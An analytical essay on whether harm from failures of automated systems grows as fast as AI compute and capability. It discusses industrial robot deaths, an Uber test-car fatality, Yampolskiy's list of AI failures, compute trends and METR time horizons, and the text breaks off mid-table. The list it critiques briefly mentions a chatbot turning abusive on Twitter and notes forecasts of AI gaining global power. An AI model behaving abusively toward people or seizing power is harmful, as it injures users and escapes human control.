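# Exponential growth in AI, and whether harm from automation failures grows with it

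## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that ordinarily take human intelligence, such as recognising a pedestrian or answering a question in plain language. These systems sometimes fail, and some of the failures hurt people. A common warning about AI combines that fact with the speed at which the technology grows, and concludes that the harm will grow at a similar speed. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

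1. Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, grows exponentially.
2. Capability, meaning what the systems can do, grows with compute.
3. Harm from isolated failures of automated systems grows at a rate similar to that of capability.

A failure is isolated if one system causes injury, loss or damage in one place and the problem does not spread to other systems. The standard examples are factory robots and driverless cars.

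### Three deaths

In January 1979 a robotic storage system at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* calls him the first human to die in this way. The Michigan Court of Appeals' opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* dates the death a day later, to 26 January. According to the opinion, Williams had gone into the third level of the storage area to look into a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him.

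A jury awarded his estate $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford, but the Michigan Supreme Court refused to allow this in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989). The family said that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton said that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. No party's account of the accident depended on how much computing the robot could do.

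In the second case, at the end of June 2015, a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a 22-year-old contractor who was helping to set it up and crushed him against a metal plate. The German broadcaster DW reported in *Volkswagen* (2015) that a company spokesman blamed human error. *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, written by safety specialists for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says it is unclear whether the cause was an engineering error or a human one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the death as incident 24, with the annotation "no AI linked to the robot".

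In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. This is the only one of the three cases in which software was supposed to perceive its surroundings and decide how to respond. The University of Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a German newsletter on criminal liability for products, attributes the crash to a reported software error and cites it alongside the Volkswagen death as one of the negative headlines that accompany rapid technical progress.

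The three deaths involved different technologies, and two of them involved industrial machines that were dangerous because of their weight and force. Listing the cases together makes them look like early points on a curve, which gives the third premise much of its intuitive appeal.

### Where the growth premises come from

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. The growth factor, g, is the ratio of a quantity to its value one year earlier. A quantity that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × gᵗ after t years, and the time it takes to double, in years, is

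doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

Suppose a firm's delivery robots cause 100 minor collisions in a year. If the yearly count grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, it goes to 150, 225, 338 and 506, doubling every 1.7 years, and reaches nearly 5,800 after ten years. If it instead rises by 50 each year, it also goes from 100 to 150 at first, but reaches 600 after ten years. The first two years of data would not be enough to tell these cases apart, and collisions increase steadily in both.

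The best-known exponential in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. It holds that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles about every two years, which is growth by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Moore's law is only about components on a chip, so predicting machines that outthink people takes a further step. The writer most closely associated with that step is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who projected exponential progress in technology forward. He forecast that computers would routinely pass the Turing test (a test of how well a machine can pretend to be human) by 2029, and that a "singularity" would come in 2045, when machines surpass people as the smartest form of life.

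Those dates appear in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, which is also the source of the harm premise. They defend Kurzweil's reliability by citing three forecasts from 1990 that they treat as fulfilled, including virtual assistants and eyeglasses that project images onto the retina. They do not count his misses, so one cannot judge the method's reliability from this record. Their own evidence for accelerating progress is a list of ten milestones between 2004 and 2016, from a driverless-car contest to a Go program that beat a world champion. The list does not measure progress in any unit, so it cannot be used to calculate a growth factor.

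Recent versions of the growth premises specify what is growing and how fast. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) open *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* by stating that AI "is advancing exponentially". They say that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months over 2010–2024, and that the difficulty of tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. Doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year, and by more than 1,000 over six years.

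O'Neill and colleagues translate this into systems that become "over three times more capable each year", though they add that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. They also argue that developing advanced AI inside an economy bent on growth is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks, but they don't specify how fast.

The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book against building superhuman AI. Its page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* says that extending a steady trend line by a year or two often works reasonably well, but that people mostly want to know which height of the line corresponds to which event in the world, and the line doesn't show that. The objection is about the arrival of powerful AI, but it applies equally to accidents. A factory manager who knows that the line will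 be three times higher next year still can't tell from it how many workers will be hurt.

### The 2016 list of failures

The paper to examine for the third premise is by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, whose name is apparently a joke about word-processing software. The paper lists past failures of AI systems by year and extrapolates from them.

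The list includes only failures of the intelligence that a system was meant to show, and only the first occurrence of each kind. It excludes failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts. Some of the examples came from Yampolskiy's contacts on Facebook and Twitter. The list has 16 entries. It starts in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that failed to solve real-world problems, and ends with six entries from 2016, including a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot and a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter.

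| Period | Entries in the 2016 list |
|---|---|
| 1959–2009 | 3 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 |
| 2016 | 6 |

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw three claims of quite different strength from this material. In the abstract, they predict that the frequency and seriousness of failures will "steadily increase". When they introduce the list, they write that the timeline "has an exponential trend". At the end of the section on failures, they predict that both failures and premeditated malevolent incidents will become more frequent and severe "proportionate to AIs' capability".

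"Steadily increase" is the weakest of these. A count that rises by one a year satisfies it, so harm could steadily increase and still fall further and further behind an exponentially growing technology. The claim that frequency and severity rise in proportion to capability is much stronger. If capability triples, there are three times as many failures and each does three times the damage, so total harm goes up ninefold. Taken literally, this means that harm grows with the square of capability, which is faster than the third premise requires. The phrase was probably not meant so exactly, since the paper contains no unit for measuring capability. The list also offers no support for the half of the prediction that concerns malevolent incidents, because the selection rules exclude them.

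The list gives weak support even to the middle claim, that the trend is exponential. An increase from four entries to six could be growth by a factor of 1.5 or the addition of two. The first-occurrence rule is a more serious problem. A thousand repetitions of the same error add nothing to the list, so it tracks how many new kinds of failure people noticed, not how often failures happened. Asking acquaintances on social media in 2016 what they remember also favors recent examples, and the list has no entries between 1983 and 2010.

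The number of failures listed depends heavily on what the compiler chooses to include. In Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, Yampolskiy later restated the argument for a general audience with 20 entries. The four additions are a story-writing program from 1977, a medical system from 2015 that rated asthma patients as lower risk, and two cases from 2016. The count for 2016 thus rose from six to eight without any new event. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledge that the list "could be grown almost infinitely", since on the broadest reading any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and each of its bugs is an AI failure.

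The list shows no clear trend in seriousness. The entry closest to catastrophe is a nuclear early-warning system's false alarm in 1983, and one of the 2016 entries is a Go program that lost a game. Two entries involve a death, the Tesla crash and the Volkswagen robot accident in Baunatal, and the second fits badly with the authors' own rules. They exclude early robot deaths on the ground that those accidents did not stem from the machines' intelligence, but they include Baunatal, where the AI Incident Database's annotators found no AI.

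The prediction could still be true, but it rests on judgement, and the list only illustrates it. The journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019), kept the wording "steadily increase" and described the list as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures, which is a fair description.

### Narrow and general AI

The authors' gravest warning, which does not depend on the list, is about superintelligent systems. They distinguish narrow AI, which cannot move to another domain without substantial redesign, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can switch domains much as a person can learn a new job. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but not sort mail. They write that when a narrow system fails, the damage is moderate, as in cybersecurity. Somebody loses money, privacy or perhaps a life, and the engineers can try again. A single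 failure of a superintelligent system could be an existential catastrophe with no chance of recovery. They therefore treat success with such a system as binary, whereas an ordinary security system can fail partially.

So they predict a gradual rise for narrow AI and a break for general AI. The break does not depend on the exponential extrapolation, so evidence that factory robots have become safer would not count against it. Nor would a rise in embarrassing chatbot failures show that the break is coming.

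A generalisation joins the two halves of the claim: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." It is plausible but leaves the failure rate open, since it would be true of a system that fails once a day or once a century. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) addresses this problem by contrasting two theories of accidents. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory of 1984 holds that accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. High reliability theory grew out of the observation that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident, through constant training, redundancy and attention to small warnings. To reconcile the two, the paper borrows a point from Shrivastava and colleagues, that an inevitable accident is of no practical importance if the expected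 wait is far longer than the system will be in service.

Williams and Yampolskiy also state the cause of the rise more carefully, writing that accidents become more common as AI increases "in capability and ubiquity". Ubiquity matters separately from capability because a mediocre system in a hundred million homes can do more total harm than a highly capable one in a laboratory.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* starts from Yampolskiy's prediction but forecasts a different shape. In its forecast, the probability and seriousness of failures rise to a peak somewhere between the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI or a group of AIs gains global power, and then decline. This is as speculative as Yampolskiy's prediction, but it shows that a rise observed today is compatible with more than one future.

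### Taking harm apart

To test the third premise one has to split harm into quantities that somebody could count. For any automated system over any period,

harm = exposure × harm rate × severity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and severity is the average harm per event. Total harm is the product of these three by definition, so separating them helps show where people disagree.

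In the Flat Rock case, exposure would be the number of times a worker entered the racks while the vehicles could move. Litton's complaint about training and the lock-out system concerned both that number and the harm rate. Severity was limited because a one-ton cart in a storage aisle can crush only whoever is standing there.

When quantities multiply, so do their growth factors:

g(harm) = g(exposure) × g(harm rate) × g(severity)

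If use of a system triples in a year, improvements halve the number of harmful events per use, and the typical event is just as severe, harm grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the improvements instead cut harmful events per use to a third, harm stays level.

Capability affects harm through the three terms of the identity, and it can push them in opposite directions. A more capable system attracts more users, which raises exposure. It makes fewer mistakes on a given task, which lowers the harm rate, but its owners may then give it harder tasks, which raises the rate again. They may also give it more authority, so that each mistake can do more harm. Harm grows as fast as capability only if the growth factors of the three terms multiply to the growth factor of capability. For the factor of 3.3 a year that follows from O'Neill and colleagues' figure, use could double while harm per use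 rose by about 64%, or use could grow 3.3-fold while harm per use stayed the same. Both are possible, but neither follows from the growth of compute.

A second identity applies to databases of AI failures, in which an incident is an event that somebody has recorded because an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Leaving the near misses aside,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported

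A count of database incidents ignores severity, because a death and an insult are one entry each. It also depends on the share of harmful events that get reported. If 1,000 harmful events happen in each of two years, and journalists report 2% of them in the first and 6% in the second, the count triples from 20 to 60 without the world becoming more dangerous.

One more quantity makes it possible to compare systems that grow at different speeds. The elasticity of harm is the percentage by which harm grows when exposure grows by 1%. Over a longer period it comes from the two growth factors:

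elasticity = ln g(harm) / ln g(exposure)

An elasticity of 1 means harm has grown in proportion to use. An elasticity of 0 means harm stayed level while use grew, and a negative one means harm fell. In the example of tripled use and a halved harm rate, the elasticity is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. If use is growing, the elasticity is below 1 exactly when harm per unit of use is falling. The measure doesn't work when use has barely changed, because the denominator is close to zero, and it is unstable when a few very large events account for most of the harm.

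If use triples every year, an elasticity of 0.37 still makes harm grow exponentially, doubling every 1.7 years. A low elasticity therefore does not by itself refute the warning, but it does refute the claim that harm grows as fast as use. After five years of tripling, use has multiplied by 243 and harm by about 7.6.

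## How fast is computing power growing, and what drives it?

The premise that compute grows exponentially is the easiest of the three to check, because chip makers publish the speed of their products and companies disclose some of what they spend on them. But people who cite it often run four quantities together:

- chip performance per dollar, which is how many calculations per second a dollar's worth of hardware can do
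- cluster performance, which is the speed of one large installation of chips
- training compute, which is the total amount of calculation that goes into making one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications
- effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so that it states how much calculation the same result would have taken with older methods

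A company that doubles its chip budget doubles the size of its cluster even if chips haven't improved. If it then runs the cluster for twice as long, it doubles training compute again without buying more chips.

The most recent figures are in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. The main source on clusters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on about 500 of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates effective compute.

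| Quantity | Growth factor per year | 90% interval | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance of leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Effective compute, past decade | about 10 | none given | under 4 months | Genewein and colleagues |

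### Chips and Moore's law

Moore's law amounts to growth by a factor of 1.41 a year, or eightfold in six years. Performance per dollar has grown at about that pace. Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent, adjusted for inflation. The result grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, slightly faster than Moore's law, though the uncertainty interval includes 1.41. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. Over nine years, that is also growth by a factor of 1.49 a year.

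Performance per dollar grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An analyst who fitted a trend line in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. The estimate relies on speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. It also prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

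In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, more of the growth in new compute comes from higher spending than from better chips. Spending on the chips in the data set rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, so the compute added each quarter grew by a factor of 40. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for three quarters.

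The relative contributions of spending and better chips change from year to year. Between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025, spending grew by a factor of about 1.6 and performance per dollar by about 1.8, so better chips contributed slightly more than spending did. Chip progress is not a minor factor, though performance per dollar improves unusually fast in a year when a new chip generation takes over the market.

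Sales of new compute are growing more slowly than they did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the growth factor for chips sold each quarter has been 2.5 since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for hardware. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock of compute on Nvidia chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, assumes that the world's stock will grow at nearly the same rate through 2027, by a factor of 2.25 a year, with the number of chips growing by a factor of 1.65 and their efficiency by 1.35.

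For the harm argument, this stock may matter more than the size of the largest training run, because exposure depends on how much people can use AI systems, and every use takes up time on some chip. Raw computing capacity is an imperfect measure of how much use the chips can support, since running a model also requires moving numbers between memory and processors, and between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate from November 2026 that accounts for this movement. By that estimate, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

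### The largest clusters

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, which they break into two roughly equal parts:

2.5 ≈ 1.6 (more chips) × 1.6 (faster chips)

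Higher spending accounts for about 70% (ln 1.9 / ln 2.5) of the growth in the leading clusters' performance. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, but their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9, partly because faster chips cost more. Performance per dollar therefore grew by a factor of only 2.5 / 1.9, or about 1.3, a year. At constant rates over six years, performance multiplies by 244, the product of a 47-fold increase in spending and a roughly 5-fold increase in performance per dollar.

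Traditional supercomputers did not have the same spending boom and improved more slowly. The fastest machine on the Top500 list, a ranking of scientific supercomputers, improved by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, close to Moore's law. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to slow growth in the government budgets that paid for most of those machines, and to AI chips that could be specialised for the kind of arithmetic AI needs most. Consistent with this explanation, the leading company clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading government and university clusters.

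The performance of the top ten systems as a group grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, but the speed record grew by a factor of only about 2 a year, because the leading system in June 2019 was far ahead of most of its contemporaries. That system was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 28,000 chips. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it was 57 times as fast as Summit. The record rose in jumps, with no change between June 2022 and June 2023 and an eightfold rise in the nine months before March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few undisclosed machines could shift the early part of the curve.

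Since then, growth has been faster than their trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. By its count, the record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, had reached 1.5 million by November 2026. In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated to 500,000 for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027. The two groups convert chips into H100-equivalents slightly differently, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. Still, two years of data that begin with a burst of construction are weak evidence for a permanently higher rate.

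### The largest training runs

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and for frontier language models the factor has been about 5 a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI, the trend in training compute among the top five models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

The total computation used in training runs could grow faster than the computing power of the clusters they ran on because companies also trained for longer. Epoch AI split an earlier estimate, that training computation grew 4.2-fold a year, into three parts.

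| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Longer training | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |

The parts multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than 4.2, because the data for each part come from a different set of models. Chip speed improved at the rate of Moore's law and accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That rate alone would make the largest run 5.6 times bigger after five years, compared with about 1,260 times bigger under the actual trend.

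According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute by a factor of 5, so the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4. Spending therefore explains more than three quarters of the growth in training compute, slightly more than it does for clusters.

Making training runs longer will soon stop helping. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the largest runs kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, a run in 2030 could last 16 months. That is longer than optimal, because a company that waits to start can train on better hardware with better methods. Once runs stop getting longer, clusters would have to grow faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

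There is already evidence that growth in training compute isn't smooth. OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about half a year earlier. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a huge body of text. Scaling up post-training properly would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a product. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

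The comparison covers only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, and OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The total compute that went into GPT-5 was therefore probably higher than for GPT-4.5. A company's total compute can grow every year even if the final training run of its best-known model does not.

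*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a similar shift in the industry. Companies used a great deal of compute for experiments on training methods before they committed to very large runs. xAI's Grok 4 was initially trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

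Public data may no longer show whether the trend has continued. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have paused, or companies may have stopped disclosing enough to estimate it.

Estimates for closed models were rough even before that. Epoch AI estimated that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range, based on company comments that the training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

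The total compute a developer uses is better documented, at least for OpenAI. The company has published its power capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into roughly a 17-fold increase in compute over two years. Power tripled each year, and compute quadrupled because chips also became more efficient. About half of the compute in 2025 went to serving users rather than to research and training.

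OpenAI's computing power could grow faster than the world's chip supply because the company was taking a larger share of that supply. As Epoch AI points out, the frontier developers still don't use most of the world's AI compute, so they can keep increasing their share for a while. Eventually their growth has to slow to the rate at which the total supply grows.

### Better algorithms

Effective compute is the most uncertain of the four quantities because it requires a measure of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. An early reference point was AlexNet, a 2012 program that classified photographs. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute a program needs to match AlexNet has since fallen by a factor of about 3 a year, and that researchers found similar rates for language models. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues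 that modern models gain a factor of about 6 a year.

The estimates differ partly because they hold different things fixed. AlexNet's accuracy is a single target in one task that researchers can follow over many years. Ho and colleagues instead link many benchmarks on a common scale, which covers more of what current models do but makes the result depend on how the scale is built. Both methods also require data on how much compute each model used, which is often a guess for recent models.

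Prices show even faster change. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 900, depending on the performance milestone. These figures are for running a model, not training it, and they include the effects of cheaper chips, better ways of serving many users at once, and competition that squeezes profit margins. Dividing the range of 5 to 10 by 1.5 to account for better chips leaves 3.3 to 6.7, which overlaps with the estimates for training. The factor of 900 is for one particular milestone, so it can't be evidence that algorithms in general became 900 times better.

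Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Matching last year's performance can become much cheaper even as the best available performance becomes more expensive.

To get effective compute, Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual factors:

1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down from 11.25 to 10 and add that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller. Using 6 for algorithms instead of 3 doubles the product to 22.5. After five years, effective compute has multiplied by 180,000 at a yearly rate of 11.25 and by 5.8 million at 22.5, which is 32 times as much.

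The multiplication also treats investment and algorithms as independent, which they probably aren't. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and developers find better algorithms through such experiments. If spending stopped growing, algorithmic progress might slow too, and effective compute would then lose more than the factor of 2.5.

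### What growth to 2030 would take

Much of the growth comes from spending, so its limits are mostly practical. An AI chip combines a processor, called the logic die, with stacks of fast memory that supply it with data. In 2025 the bottlenecks in production were this memory and the advanced packaging that joins the parts, not the logic dies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Putting more transistors on the logic die, which is what people usually mean when they cite Moore's law, does not relieve either shortage.

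Money is also becoming tight. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies can spend more than their operations bring in, but only by drawing on savings, borrowing or finding new investors, who will want to see revenue.

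Projecting forward from Colossus shows what a constant growth factor requires. In March 2025, its hardware cost was about $7 billion and it needed 300 megawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues extend their trends from there to June 2030, 63 months later. Power requirements had been doubling every 13 months.

performance: 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second × 2.5^5.25 ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP per second

hardware cost: $7 billion × 1.9^5.25 ≈ $200 billion

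power: 300 megawatts × 2^(63/13) ≈ 9 gigawatts

The buildings and power equipment would add about $90 billion. Pilz and colleagues think companies could probably find the money, and that the two million chips such a cluster needs would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production. They consider power the main obstacle. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. All the chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Companies could get around the limit by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

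The faster pace since 2024 would be much harder to sustain. In spring 2026 the largest data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It used 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the capacity of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months until June 2030, it would grow 156-fold. Even if energy efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year and performance per dollar by 1.49, the largest data center would then need about 50 gigawatts and cost about $1 trillion.

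Suppose budgets had stopped growing in 2025. A $7 billion cluster in June 2030 would still be about 4 times as fast as Colossus if performance per dollar improved at the rate Pilz and colleagues found for clusters, or about 8 times as fast at Epoch AI's more recent rate for chips. If budgets kept growing as before, the factor would be about 120. Compute would grow exponentially in either case, but the rate that makes warnings about AI so striking depends on investors increasing their spending.

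## Does AI capability grow exponentially as well?

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike compute, which is measured in floating-point operations that are the same in 2026 as they were in 2010. Researchers who measure capability in different ways get curves of different shapes from the same models. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially, while a widely used index of test results has risen by about the same number of points each year. Scores on any single test follow an S-shaped curve, because they can't go above 100%.

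### From human working time to a time horizon

The exponential curve comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number:

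1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score automatically. The version it used from January 2026 has 228, mostly from software engineering, and the longest take a person about 30 hours.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. It has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so there it relies on an expert's estimate.
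3. The AI system attempts the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. How long the AI takes doesn't count.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, with less weight on tasks that have many near-duplicates.

The fitted curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The number α is higher for more able systems, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

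Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The curve gives it an 86% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 15% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this use of human time by showing that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. METR's explanation is that AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together.

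### Four minutes to sixteen hours

The horizons below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January update by METR (2026). METR later corrected a modelling error, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
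| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | none given |

Mythos was the last model on this version of the chart. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the last row is a lower bound. Even so, the horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years.

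How fast it doubles depends on where one starts counting.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | nearly 300-fold |

METR rounds the first figure to seven months, the doubling time that O'Neill and colleagues use. The often-quoted "four months", as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is close to the figure since 2023. Dror Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts a later fit to METR's results for 26 models, which gives almost the same long-run values of 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. The 89-day figure depends on a short period and few models, so planning around the 17-fold annual growth it implies would be rash when the same data also support fourfold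 growth.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

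### One course of progress in three shapes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into a single score. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school exams, to estimate the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scores 167. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year. The index has therefore risen roughly in a straight line since 2024.

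The zero of the ECI is arbitrary, so a gain of 14 points a year doesn't mean that capability grows 9% a year. Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every score without losing any information, and the same gain would then be about 1%.

Linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in METR's time horizon, measured in hours, can describe the same progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24.2 points while the horizon doubled 5.9 times, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 4 points. At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about every 100 days, which falls within METR's range of estimates. This conversion rests on only two models, but it shows no conflict between the two measures.

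A percentage score follows a third growth curve. In a hypothetical series of models, the horizon grows eightfold each year, β = 0.6 as before, and an index gains 5 points with every doubling.

| Year | Index score | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
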